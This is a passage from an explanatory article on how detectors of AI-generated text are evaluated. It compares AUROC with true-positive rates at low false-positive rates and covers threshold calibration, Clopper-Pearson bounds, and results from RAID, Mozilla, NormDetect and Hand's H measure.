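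For reviews by GPT-4o alone, Wild still had an AUROC of 0.925, but its TPR at 1% FPR was 0%. Its ROC curve must have a dent, because a curve with the same AUROC that bends only one way would catch at least 7% at that FPR. Some of the human reviews must have scored above practically all of GPT-4o's, as in the invented example with 11 misplaced human texts. Since so few human texts are above the threshold, a handful of unusual reviews could be responsible, but a handful would also be enough to cause this problem in real use.

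### How well does AUROC predict the TPR at a low FPR?

Tufts and colleagues then correlated AUROC with the TPR at each FPR, across all their tasks, detectors and generators. The correlation was highest for FPRs between 0.4 and 0.6 and much lower below 0.2 and above 0.8. This is roughly what one would expect, because AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs, and that average tends to be closest to the TPR in the middle of the curve. AUROC is therefore most informative about settings at which a detector flags around half of all human texts, which few people would use.

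But the correlation at low FPRs was still about 0.75, which Tufts and colleagues call reasonable. A detector with a higher AUROC usually catches more AI-generated text at 1% FPR, so on this evidence AUROC is a weak but still useful guide to performance at low FPRs.

How weak the correlation is between AUROC and TPR at 1% FPR depends on which detectors are compared. The AUROCs in the appendix run from 0.18 to 0.97 for single combinations of detector, task and generator, and much of the correlation probably comes from the difference between very poor detectors and decent ones. Among the 31 combinations with an AUROC above 0.9, the TPR runs from 0% to 80%, and its correlation with AUROC is only about 0.2. Such a narrow range inevitably lowers the correlation somewhat, but developers who publish a new detector are usually competing within that range. The highest AUROC, 0.973, belongs to RADAR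 on translations by Phi-3, where its TPR was 36%.

*ARB* (2026), a benchmark that includes text rewritten by language models, reports TPR at 1% FPR as its main result and AUROC as a secondary one for this reason. The detectors it tested could also have a respectable AUROC and catch almost nothing at 1% FPR.

The best evidence in AUROC's favour comes from outside text detection. In *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023) tested whether AUROC gives "a false sense of comfort". They ran four standard algorithms for finding unusual data points, with many settings, on benchmarks made from 36 public datasets. Within each dataset they ranked the results by several measures and compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on.

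AUROC had a correlation of 0.69 with the TPR at 5% FPR and 0.65 with the TPR at 1% FPR. A correlation of 0.65 means that, leaving ties aside, the two measures put about five pairs in six in the same order. The TPRs at 5% and 1% FPR had a correlation of only 0.67 with each other, so AUROC predicted the ranking at 1% FPR nearly as well as the TPR at 5% FPR did.

Škvára and colleagues also calculated how much TPR a user would lose by choosing a detector with the wrong measure. For a user who needed a high TPR at 1% FPR, choosing by AUROC gave a TPR that was, on average, 2.4% lower in relative terms than the best available. The loss was 4.5% when choosing by the TPR at 5% FPR, 0.9% when choosing by the area under the ROC curve between 0% and 5% FPR, and 0.5% when choosing by the area between 0% and 1% FPR. They concluded that AUROC is not a particularly bad choice for comparing detectors and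 that extreme failures seem to be rare, although they couldn't rule them out. They still preferred measures weighted towards low FPRs for choosing a detector to use.

This is hard to reconcile with the results for Wild and Binoculars on the reviews, unless the shapes of the curves explain the difference. In the normal model, if two detectors have the same b, the one with the higher AUROC has the higher TPR at every FPR, so AUROC can mislead only when b differs. Many of the entries that Škvára and colleagues ranked were the same algorithm with different settings, and their curves may well have had similar shapes. A text detection table often compares a trained classifier with a zero-shot score, and there is little reason to expect their scores for human text to have the same spread. AUROC is therefore a safer guide for choosing between versions of Fast-DetectGPT than for choosing between Wild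 and Binoculars.

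## What does a true-positive rate at 5% false positives mean in practice?

A detector running at 5% FPR wrongly flags one human-written text in twenty as AI-generated. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people whose writing is flagged.

### Setting the threshold

An evaluator first sets the threshold using only human texts. Suppose there are 1,000 of them. The detector scores each one, and the 50th-highest score becomes the threshold, because 50 texts, or 5%, score at or above it. This is the 95th percentile of the human scores. The detector then scores the machine texts, and the evaluator counts those at or above the threshold. If 730 out of 1,000 are, the TPR at 5% FPR is 73%. For 1% FPR, the threshold would be the tenth-highest human score, and for 0.1% FPR, the highest.

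The evaluator sets the threshold using only human texts, so a new language model can lower the TPR but can't change the FPR. A new kind of human text can change the FPR, and the evaluator must then reset the threshold to bring it back to 5%.

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, applied this rule to 12 detectors. For each detector, they started at a threshold of 0.5 and moved towards the one that flagged 5% of human texts, turning back and halving the step whenever they overshot. The search stopped when the FPR was within 0.05 percentage points of 5%, or after 50 rounds. It usually succeeded, though Fast-DetectGPT had FPRs between 4.6% and 5.9% on different kinds of text. The "accuracy" they report is the TPR, because they compute it on machine texts only.

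RAID set a separate threshold for each of eight kinds of text, and for some detectors these thresholds were far apart. RADAR's threshold was 0.016 for recipes and 0.997 for film reviews, while Binoculars' thresholds all fell between 0.077 and 0.099. RAID's figures therefore apply to a user who knows what kind of text is coming and has human-written examples of it. Someone who ran RADAR with a single threshold for everything would get different error rates.

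### What the rate means for honest writers

A false-positive rate is easier to judge as a number of people. The table shows how many of 1,000 honest writers a detector would flag if each handed in one essay, and how many it would flag at least once if each handed in ten.

| FPR | Flagged over one essay | Flagged at least once over ten essays |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 401 |
| 1% | 10 | 96 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10 |

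The last column assumes that a detector's mistakes on one person's essays are independent, which is unlikely. Someone whose style resembles a language model's will probably keep that style from one essay to the next. The detector would then wrongly flag fewer people than the table suggests, but some of them repeatedly.

The mistakes also fall unevenly across groups of writers. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026), a case study of people writing in a second language, assumes that recurring features of their academic prose make it predictable, and detectors treat predictability as a sign of machine text. Dugan and colleagues also cite earlier evidence of bias against non-native writers of English and say their own results are consistent with it. An overall FPR of 1% could therefore hide a much higher rate for some students and a rate near zero for others.

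### Which rate suits which use?

At a lower FPR, a detector wrongly flags fewer honest writers but misses more machine text. Raising the FPR from 1% to 5% means 40 more false accusations per 1,000 honest writers, while the gain in TPR depends on the detector. In the tests by Tufts and colleagues, the gain was 9 percentage points for Binoculars and 31 for LogRank.

Detectors need the lowest false-positive rate when a flag leads to a penalty without anyone checking it. Chicago Booth Review, a business school magazine, notes that a false accusation can do lasting damage to a reputation. A university that receives 20,000 honest essays a term would make 1,000 false accusations at 5% FPR, 200 at 1% and 20 at 0.1%. Even 20 seems too many if the accused have no way to clear themselves. Dugan and colleagues oppose any disciplinary use of detectors, at least until the field adopts better evaluation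 standards.

If a flag only leads to a closer look, a false-positive rate of around 1% may be tolerable. A reviewer would have to clear ten of every 1,000 honest essays, and could ask for drafts or talk to the writer. At 5%, there would be 50 to clear, and a busy reviewer might start to rely on the detector's score. The review only helps if it draws on evidence other than that score. The share of flagged essays that are machine text also depends on how common machine text is among the submissions.

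When a detector filters web pages in bulk, for instance to keep machine text out of a language model's training data, a false positive removes one page of human writing and accuses no one. An FPR of 5%, or even 10%, may therefore be acceptable if it lets the filter remove more machine text. Much of the human writing wrongly removed would be predictable text, so a developer who wanted second-language writers in the data would still need to check what was lost.

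### What RAID tested

RAID is large because Dugan and colleagues combined every condition with every other. They collected 14,971 human texts of eight kinds: paper abstracts, book summaries, news, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia introductions. They gave each text's title to 11 language models and asked for a text of the same kind. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and included open models from the Llama, Mistral and MPT families.

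Dugan and colleagues generated text with each model once by always choosing the most probable next token and once by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Where the model supported it, they repeated both with a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less probable. This produced 509,014 machine texts. They then made 11 altered copies of each text, using attacks such as paraphrasing, misspelling and replacing letters with lookalikes, which brought the total to over 6 million.

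Four of the 12 detectors were trained classifiers, four used probabilities from existing language models, and four were commercial products. Dugan and colleagues did not train any of them on RAID. The newest generators in the benchmark date from 2023, so its TPRs are a poor guide to how well detectors catch text from today's models.

They first found that the detectors could reach the very high accuracies their developers advertised, but only at similarly high FPRs. Winston's developers advertised 99.98% accuracy for their commercial detector, but at 5% FPR it caught 71.0% of the machine texts that had not been attacked. Most detectors' TPRs dropped steeply as the permitted FPR fell, although Binoculars still performed well.

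Some detectors could not reach a low FPR. ZeroGPT's lowest was 16.9%, compared with 0.88% for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.62% for Originality. This happens when many human texts share the highest score. ZeroGPT flagged 52% of human recipes at a threshold of 1.0, the top of its scale. Any higher threshold would flag nothing, so a user who needed an FPR of 5% or less on recipes could not use the detector for them.

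### What happens if nobody tunes the threshold?

Many detectors give a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability, so 0.5 seems a natural threshold for separating human from machine text. Dugan and colleagues measured how many human texts each detector would flag at that threshold and three others. The last column of the table shows how much machine text not altered to evade detection each detector caught after they set its threshold for a 5% FPR.

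| Detector | FPR at 0.25 | at 0.5 | at 0.75 | at 0.95 | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base (trained on GPT-2) | 8.71% | 6.59% | 5.18% | 3.38% | 59.1% |
| RoBERTa large (trained on GPT-2) | 6.14% | 2.91% | 1.46% | 0.25% | 56.7% |
| RoBERTa base (trained on ChatGPT) | 21.6% | 15.8% | 15.1% | 10.4% | 44.8% |
| RADAR | 7.48% | 3.48% | 2.17% | 1.23% | 70.9% |
| GLTR | 100% | 99.3% | 21.0% | 0.05% | 62.6% |
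| Fast-DetectGPT | 47.3% | 23.2% | 13.1% | 1.70% | 73.6% |
| LLMDet | 97.9% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 75.3% | 35.0% |
| Binoculars | 0.07% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 79.6% |
| GPTZero | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 66.5% |
| Originality | 0.47% | 0.25% | 0.17% | 0.07% | 85.0% |
| Winston | 0.75% | 0.55% | 0.38% | 0.21% | 71.0% |
| ZeroGPT | 1.71% | 1.42% | 1.21% | 0.90% | 65.5% (at a higher FPR) |

At a threshold of 0.5, GLTR flagged nearly every human text and Fast-DetectGPT flagged almost a quarter of them. Both are respectable detectors once tuned, but their raw scores aren't probabilities, so 0.5 has no special meaning on their scales. An FPR of zero can be just as uninformative. Binoculars needed a threshold below 0.1 to reach 5% FPR, so at 0.5 it probably flags hardly any machine text either.

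The FPRs for the four commercial products look too low. ZeroGPT can't have an FPR of 0.90% at a threshold of 0.95 if its FPR never drops below 16.9%. Both figures would fit 135 flagged texts, which is 16.9% of 800 and 0.90% of 14,971. The most likely explanation is that Dugan and colleagues ran the commercial products on only 100 human texts of each kind (800 in total) but divided by the size of the whole human collection (14,971). In that case, the true rates are about 19 times as high. At a threshold of 0.5, Winston would have flagged about 10% of human texts, Originality about 5% and ZeroGPT about 27%, while GPTZero's rate would still be close to zero.

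Dugan and colleagues conclude that to use an open trained classifier safely, people must first calibrate it on the kind of human text it will be used to check. Their figures support the same advice for Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR.

### The evaluator's threshold and the product's threshold

RAID's figures for 5% FPR show how each detector performs after someone has set its threshold using labelled human texts. A customer usually gets a threshold that the developer chose using other texts, or a verdict with no visible threshold, so the FPR on the customer's own documents could be almost anything. In the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?*, the economist Brian Jabarian describes finding many detectors that claimed 99% success, which a user could check only by running a test.

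The detector OpenAI released in January 2023 had a fixed setting, at which it reportedly labelled 26% of machine texts and 9% of human texts as likely AI-written. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

Binoculars is a better detector. Hans and colleagues, who developed it, reported that it caught over 90% of text from ChatGPT and other models at 0.01% FPR, or one false positive in 10,000 human texts. Mozilla tested the published program, with its original threshold, on 990,000 human texts and 340,000 machine texts by GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-J and ChatGPT. Binoculars caught 43% of the machine texts and flagged about 0.7% of the human ones, or one in 140, which is 70 times the FPR that Hans and colleagues had reported.

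When Mozilla's researcher asked Hans about this, he offered three possible reasons. Much of the machine text came from old models such as GPT-2, on which Binoculars might do worse. It works best on texts of about 256 tokens, and many in the collection were longer or shorter. It also works best in English, and the collection might contain other languages.

The first reason may well explain much of the low TPR, and it makes the comparison of 43% with 90% rather unfair to Binoculars. It can't explain the FPR, because the age of the generators doesn't affect human texts. A casual look through the collection turned up only English. To test the effect of length, the researcher dropped every text under 1,024 characters (about 256 tokens) and cut the rest to that length. The FPR fell to 0.4%, still 40 times the rate originally claimed, and the TPR hardly changed.

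Mozilla's test gives a single point on the ROC curve, so it can't show whether Binoculars ranked these texts badly or had its threshold in the wrong place. A stricter threshold might have brought the FPR down to 0.01% while still catching a useful share of the machine text, or it might have caught very little. Either way, someone who installed the program and trusted the advertised rate would have gotten the same result. Both FPRs can be correct for the texts they were measured on, and Mozilla's researcher accepts that Hans and colleagues reported their results truthfully. But an FPR measured on one collection of human texts may not hold for another.

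### Youden's J

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, faced the same problem with commercial detectors whose developers don't disclose their thresholds. They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 Amazon reviews, 200 blog posts, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart of similar length to every text. Jabarian and Imas then ran three commercial detectors (Pangram, Originality and GPTZero) and an open RoBERTa classifier trained on GPT-2's output.

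In one comparison, they chose the threshold that maximises Youden's J:

J = TPR − FPR

Youden's J is TPR minus FPR, and the threshold that maximizes it gives the point highest above the diagonal on the ROC plot. For the ten documents in the first section, J is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 at a threshold of 0.60 and at most 0.4 at any other. Maximizing J would therefore mean flagging one human text in five. J weights a percentage point of TPR and a percentage point of FPR equally, and few people who risk falsely accusing someone would accept that trade-off.

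The problem is small for good detectors because the threshold that maximizes Youden's J puts them near the top left corner of the ROC plot. At these thresholds, Pangram's false-positive rate was between 0% and 0.75%, depending on the genre. Originality's went up to 2.2% and GPTZero's to 2.4%. The RoBERTa classifier, at its own J-maximizing thresholds, flagged between 31% and 78% of human texts.

All of these are best-case figures, because Jabarian and Imas chose each threshold separately for each genre, using the same texts on which they measured the errors. Pangram's threshold ranged from 0.0021 for restaurant reviews to 1.0 for novels. In the first version of the paper, from August 2025, they called these thresholds "detector-optimized", which could suggest that the vendors had set them. The September revision reports the same figures but uses that term only for the vendors' own hidden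 thresholds. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an October brief on the study, still uses the August wording.

The brief also states that open-source options misclassify up to 78% of human text, but that figure comes from a single old classifier. Jabarian and Imas didn't test Binoculars or Fast-DetectGPT. Even for the classifier they did test, the numbers look odd. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, it flagged 95% of their human texts, while what seems to be the same classifier flagged 6.6% in RAID. Jabarian and Imas state that they used its probability for the AI class, but using the probability for the human class by mistake would produce this pattern.

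### Setting the limit on false positives first

Jabarian and Imas recommend a policy cap instead. The user decides on the highest acceptable FPR, then sets each detector's threshold to catch as much machine text as possible within that limit. This is RAID's procedure, except that the user chooses the rate. For schools they suggest a strict cap, partly so that students who only correct their grammar with an AI tool are unlikely to be flagged. They consider caps between 0.5% and 1% reasonable.

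Of the four generators, Claude Opus 4 was the hardest for GPTZero and Originality to detect. The detectors caught the following shares of its texts:

| Detector | TPR with a cap of 0.01% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98.24% | 99.65% | 99.85% | 99.95% |
| Originality | 48.71% | 76.96% | 86.32% | 99.23% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0% | 97.09% | 97.09% |
| RoBERTa | 0% | 0.35% | 0.55% | 3.21% |

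A set of 1,992 human texts is too small to properly test a false-positive cap of 0.01%, which would allow only about 0.2 false positives. In the column for that cap, Pangram, Originality and RoBERTa each flagged one human text, which is an FPR of 0.05%.

GPTZero caught 97% of the machine texts with FPR capped at 1%, but none with the cap at 0.5%. Its scores were almost all close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 left its FPR at 0.71%, or about 14 human texts. These 14 evidently shared the top score with most of the machine texts. A cap of 0.5% allows only nine false positives, so GPTZero could meet it only by flagging nothing. ZeroGPT had the same kind of minimum FPR in RAID, but at a much higher level.

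GPTZero's AUROC on Claude Opus 4's texts was still between 0.96 and 1.00 in every genre, because few human texts shared the top score and AUROC counts a tie between a human text and an AI text as half right. To run GPTZero at 0.5% FPR, the user would have to choose at random which texts with the same score to flag, and GPTZero would then catch about 68% of the AI texts.

The order of the two weaker commercial products also depends on the false-positive cap. Originality catches more of Claude Opus 4's texts than GPTZero at 5%, fewer at 1%, and far more at 0.5%, where GPTZero catches none. Someone who needed a 0.5% FPR but saw only the TPR at 1% would therefore choose GPTZero over Originality. Pangram comes first at every cap.

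To cap false positives at 5%, a user needs a set of texts that are known to be written by people and that resemble the texts being checked. A school could use essays written before language models were available, if its assignments and students have not changed much since. The detector must also show its scores, because a user cannot adjust the threshold of a product that returns only a verdict.

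## How far can a rate measured at a low false-positive rate be trusted?

The TPR at a low FPR is closer than AUROC to what a user needs to know, but it depends on the few human texts that score highest. With 500 human texts, as in each task that Tufts and colleagues tested, the threshold for 1% FPR is the fifth-highest human score. Another sample of 500 would have a different fifth-highest score, and therefore a different TPR.

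### How many human texts are enough?

Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold flags five of 500 human texts. The measured FPR is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true FPR, the rate over all texts of that kind, runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. For a university with 20,000 honest essays a term, that range corresponds to about 60 to 460 false accusations.

If the evaluator instead sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of the 500 scores, the true FPR probably lies between 0.3% and 2.0%, which is hardly more precise. The TPR is uncertain too. The detector with normally distributed scores, equal spreads and an AUROC of 0.90 has a TPR of 30% at a true FPR of 1%, but an evaluator with 500 human texts could easily measure anything from 18% to 41%.

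Users mostly care about the upper end of the interval. Clopper and Pearson published an exact way to calculate it in 1934. If a detector flags k of n human texts, the one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i texts out of n. The left-hand side is the probability of flagging k texts or fewer if the true FPR is p. It shrinks as p grows, and the bound is the point where it reaches 5%.

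A detector with a true FPR of 1% would flag ten of 1,000 human texts on average. It would flag four or fewer only about 3% of the time, so four flags are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.91%. It would flag five or fewer about 7% of the time, so with five flags the bound rises to 1.05%.

If the detector flags none of the n human texts, the equation reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and the upper bound p on the FPR is roughly 3/n. Showing that the FPR is below 1% therefore requires at least 300 human texts. Showing that it is below 0.1% requires about 3,000, and below 0.01% about 30,000.

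### NormDetect's check in every section

Cui and colleagues used this bound to test NormDetect, their detector for websites. They treated RAID's eight kinds of text as the sections of one site. NormDetect first cleans up unusual characters in a text, then computes a weighted average of the text's Binoculars score and the output of a small classifier trained for the section it belongs to.

To choose the weight, they divided the training texts into five parts, fitted the classifiers on four and tested them on the fifth, rotating through all five. They discarded any weight that gave an FPR above 0.5% in any of the five tests and kept the one with the highest average TPR among the rest. They then used 3,000 other human texts to set a single threshold for the whole site at 0.1% FPR. Only three of those texts can score above that threshold, so the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02%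 to 0.24%.

For this reason they checked the threshold on 7,521 more human texts, 1,000 from each section except reviews, which had 521. A detector passes if the upper bound on its false-positive rate is at most 1% in every section and overall. That allows at most four flagged texts in a section of 1,000 and one in reviews. They measured the TPR on 600 machine texts, most of them altered to evade detection.

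| Detector | TPR | Human texts flagged (of 7,521) | Highest bound in any section | Sections failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 82.8% | 7 | 1.20% | reviews |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.3% | 21 | 1.44% | poetry, Reddit |
| AdaDetectGPT | 56.3% | 16 | 1.57% | poetry |
| NormDetect | 55.5% | 8 | 0.91% | none |
| Binoculars on cleaned text | 50.5% | 7 | 0.91% | none |

The three detectors with a higher TPR than NormDetect all fail. DeBERTa-v3 is a language model that Cui and colleagues trained as a classifier, and AdaDetectGPT adds a trained component to a score like Fast-DetectGPT's.

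The evidence that Fast-DetectGPT exceeded its intended FPR is fairly convincing. It flagged 21 human texts (0.28%), including eight poems, which is nearly three times the intended rate. When Cui and colleagues lowered NormDetect's threshold until it also flagged 21 human texts, its TPR rose to 61.2%, slightly above Fast-DetectGPT's 60.3%. That difference could be due to chance. Fast-DetectGPT had seemed better only because it was running at a higher FPR.

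DeBERTa-v3's failure is much weaker evidence. It flagged one fewer human text than NormDetect and caught about 50% more machine text, but it failed because two of its seven false positives were reviews. If it had flagged only one review, its bound would have been 0.91%, and it would have passed with by far the highest TPR. A detector with a true FPR of 0.1% on reviews would flag two or more out of 521 about one time in ten. NormDetect's place as the best detector to pass therefore depends on a single human review, and 521 reviews are too few to show whether DeBERTa-v3 is safe to use on reviews.

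Passing the test doesn't show that a detector's FPR is as low as 0.1% in every section, because the limit is 1%. Showing that would take about 3,000 human texts per section, with none flagged. NormDetect's upper bound on FPR for all sections combined is 0.19%.

The 0.5% cap during training also does not ensure that a detector passes. With a different pair of scoring models, Gemma-4-31B, the same procedure selected a detector that used only the classifiers. That detector failed because it flagged five Reddit posts, which put the upper bound on its false-positive rate at 1.05%.

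Small differences in TPR call for the same caution. With the classifier's weight set to zero, NormDetect ranks texts exactly as Binoculars does on cleaned text, yet the two had TPRs of 49.3% and 50.5% because the search for a threshold stopped at slightly different points. NormDetect's gain over Binoculars was 5.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3.0 to 7.2 that reflects the choice of machine texts but not of calibration texts. When Cui and colleagues drew new sets of both, the gain was 3.2 points in one case and 4.7 in the other.

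Setting separate thresholds for different groups of text makes the shortage of human texts worse. MCP, another method tested, sets a threshold for each range of text lengths. At 0.1% FPR it needs at least 999 human texts in each range, because a new human text has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring above all n calibration texts. When the ranges were 100 tokens wide, most held fewer than 999 human texts, so MCP never flagged anything in them.

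### Thresholds set on the test texts

RAID and many other evaluations set the threshold on the same human texts that they use to report the FPR. The reported FPR therefore matches the target by construction, even if the detector would have a different FPR on other texts.

Setting a detector's threshold on the same human texts used to test it introduces little bias on average, provided that new texts are of the same kind. If the threshold is the fifth-highest of 500 human scores, the true FPR averages 5/501 over many samples, or almost exactly 1%. For any one sample, the true FPR can be well above or below 1%, and the test result won't show this. Developers who try many versions of a detector on the same texts will also tend to keep versions that scored well by chance.

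The remedy is to use separate texts for each step. In its main experiment, *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* used 500 human texts to tune the detectors, 500 to set the threshold and 2,000 for the test, for each combination of dataset and generator. It kept every human text in the same set as its machine-written versions. With a target of 5%, Binoculars had an average FPR of 4.48% on the test texts, and a version that limits the influence of single tokens had 4.82%. The random choice of 500 calibration texts typically moves the FPR by about one percentage point in a single combination, so these averages are about as close to 5% as one could hope.

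Such a split solves the problem only for texts from the same collection. Mozilla tested Binoculars on human texts from other sources and found an FPR 70 times the published one. A developer can get some warning of such an increase by testing on a kind of text that was not used to set the threshold.

Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, make a related objection. A deployed detector has one threshold, chosen before anyone knows which model wrote the text, and the TPR at a fixed FPR doesn't show how much the right threshold varies. They propose a stability score. For each scenario, such as a generator or a style of writing, they find the threshold that maximises Youden's J and record the FPR there. The score is

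stability = exp(−10 ln 2 × σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of those FPRs. It is 1 if they are all equal and 0.5 if σ is ten percentage points.

The stability score doesn't measure what it was meant to measure, because it uses a new threshold for every scenario. A detector that needed a threshold of 0.1 for news and 0.9 for reviews would get a perfect score if its FPR was 2% at both. The score is also lenient, since a detector with an FPR of 1% in half of the scenarios and 5% in the other half would lose only 13%. Fixing one threshold and reporting the FPR in each scenario, as Cui and colleagues did, would be more informative.

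### Why 5%, or 1%, or 0.1%?

Any single FPR is somewhat arbitrary, and the choice can change which detector ranks higher. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) argues that the ROC curves of competing classifiers often cross because developers improve their methods in small steps. They therefore usually compare classifiers that are nearly equally good, and one is unlikely to be better than the other at every threshold. Hand cites a comparison by Provost and colleagues in which one classifier was best across the whole curve on only one of ten datasets.

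The choice of target FPR also affects how large a detector's advantage appears. Cui and colleagues compared NormDetect with Binoculars on cleaned text at four target FPRs. Their main result, a gain of 5.0 points at 0.1%, was more than twice the gain at any of the higher targets. The 0.1% target suited their goal of a detector for websites with very few false accusations, but a reader with a different use in mind should expect a smaller gain.

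A test at a fixed false-positive rate can also become too easy. Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, describe a three-month competition on RAID that attracted 23 detectors from nine teams. Entrants could train on the same kinds of text, from the same generators, as in the test. Five entries, four from Leidos and one from Pangram, caught more than 99% of unaltered machine texts at 5% FPR. Binoculars, which was not trained on RAID, caught 79.0%.

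At 5% FPR, Leidos's best entry caught 99.4% of machine texts and Pangram's caught 99.3%, too small a difference to show which is better. There were 200 human texts of each kind, so 5% FPR meant flagging ten of them, and the true FPR could have been from about 2% to 9%. A stricter FPR would separate the best entries only if there were enough human texts to measure it. At 1% FPR, the threshold for each kind would depend on two texts. RAID has roughly 40 machine texts for every human one, but testing detectors at a low FPR requires more human texts than machine texts.

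Dugan and colleagues give class imbalance as a reason for not using AUROC, although it has no effect on AUROC.

Dugan and colleagues also doubt that the 99% would carry over to other texts. For example, all the machine-written recipes had numbered steps, and none of the human ones did. After they removed the most obvious giveaways, the result of a classifier they had trained on RAID fell from 92.67 to 89.67. The human test texts came from public datasets that the entrants had links to, so some detectors might have seen them in training. Those detectors would then give the human texts lower scores, which would lower the threshold and raise the TPR. They consider this unlikely because the test texts are a tiny fraction of those datasets.

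### Averaging over the low end

Partial AUROC avoids dependence on a single point by using the area under the low end of the curve:

partial AUROC = ∫₀^0.05 TPR(f) df

A perfect detector has a partial AUROC of 0.05 between 0% and 5% FPR. Dividing the partial AUROC by 0.05 gives the average TPR over this range. With 500 human texts, this average uses the 25 highest human scores, so one unusual text affects it less than it affects a threshold at 1% FPR.

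Another common rescaling makes the result look like an ordinary AUROC, with 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones. Random scores have a partial area of 0.05²/2 = 0.00125, so for a detector with partial area A the formula is

rescaled value = ½ × (1 + (A − 0.00125) ÷ (0.05 − 0.00125))

A detector with an average TPR of 41% in this range scores 0.70 on this second scale, so a paper that reports a partial AUROC has to state which rescaling it uses.

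The 5% limit is still a choice, and if two curves cross, a different limit can reverse the detectors' ranking. FPRs below 0.1% make up only a fiftieth of the range, so performance there has little effect on partial AUROC. However, in tests by Škvára and colleagues, partial AUROC worked better than the TPR at 5% FPR for choosing a detector to run at 1% FPR.

Ayoobi and colleagues replace the sharp limit with weights that fade as the FPR rises:

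weighted AUROC = (1/Z) × ∫₀¹ TPR(f) × exp(−kf) df, with Z = (1 − exp(−k))/k

They set k = 20 ln 2, or about 13.9, so that the weight halves with every five percentage points of FPR. They chose 5% because earlier papers usually report the TPR at an FPR of 5% or lower.

Every FPR has some weight, and a small change in k makes only a small difference. But half of the total weight lies above 5% FPR, and only about 13% lies below 1%. Random scores have a weighted AUROC of 0.07, compared with 0.5 for ordinary AUROC. A weighted average also can't be converted into a number of false accusations.

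The three normal detectors with an AUROC of 0.90 show how the measures differ. As before, b is the spread of the human scores divided by the spread of the machine scores.

| b | AUROC | Weighted AUROC | Average TPR, 0–5% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 41% | 57% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 15% | 34% | 4% |

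The detectors rank in the same order on every measure except AUROC. By weighted AUROC, the third detector looks about half as good as the first, but at 1% FPR it catches less than a tenth as much AI text.

### A logarithmic axis

An evaluator can also plot the whole ROC curve with a logarithmic FPR axis, on which every factor of ten has the same width. FPRs below 1% occupy a hundredth of the width of an ordinary plot, but half the width of a logarithmic one that runs from 0.01% to 100%. Readers can then find the FPR they need and see whether two curves cross near it.

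A ROC curve with a logarithmic false-positive axis shows more than any single number, but it doesn't provide a score for ranking detectors in a table. The area under the curve wouldn't help much, because a logarithmic axis never reaches zero, so the area depends on where the plot starts.

The left side is also the noisiest part of the curve, and the logarithmic axis enlarges it. With 500 human texts, the lowest FPR above zero is 0.2%, which is one flagged text. The 95% confidence interval for the true FPR at that point runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, a factor of more than 200. No data support the curve to the left of 0.2%. Such a plot should therefore include the number of human texts and preferably confidence intervals.

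### Hand's criticism of AUROC

AUROC includes the wrong FPRs, a fault that partial and weighted AUROC correct. Hand argues that AUROC has a deeper fault in that it measures different classifiers by different standards.

His argument starts from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let c be the cost of missing a machine text, as a share of the combined cost of one miss and one false flag. If a false flag is nine times as bad as a miss, c is 0.1. Let π be the share of machine text. The expected loss per document at a given threshold is then

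loss = c × π × (1 − TPR) + (1 − c) × (1 − π) × FPR

A user who knows c can choose the threshold with the smallest loss. If the curve is concave, this means flagging a text when the probability that a person wrote it, given its score, is below c. With c = 0.1, the user flags only texts that are more than 90% likely to be machine-written.

Most evaluators don't know c, so they might average the smallest loss over a range of possible values. Hand shows that AUROC amounts to such an average. If the thresholds have the same distribution as the scores of all the texts together, the average is

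average smallest loss = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC)

The problem is that this weights the values of c differently for each detector. Each threshold is the best one for some value of c, but which value depends on the detector's scores. A good detector scores most texts as almost certainly human or almost certainly AI, so most of its thresholds correspond to very unequal costs. A poor detector seldom gives such scores, and most of its thresholds correspond to nearly equal costs.

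Suppose the normal model with equal spreads holds and there are as many human texts as machine texts. The possibility that a false flag is at least nine times as bad as a miss then gets 42% of the weight for a detector with an AUROC of 0.99, 20% for one with 0.90, and 0.3% for one with 0.70. But the harm of a false flag doesn't depend on which detector raised it. Hand compares using different weights for different detectors to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller by comparing the numbers.

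His alternative, the H measure, uses the same weights for every detector:

H = 1 − (average smallest loss ÷ the same average for a useless detector), with weight 6c(1 − c)

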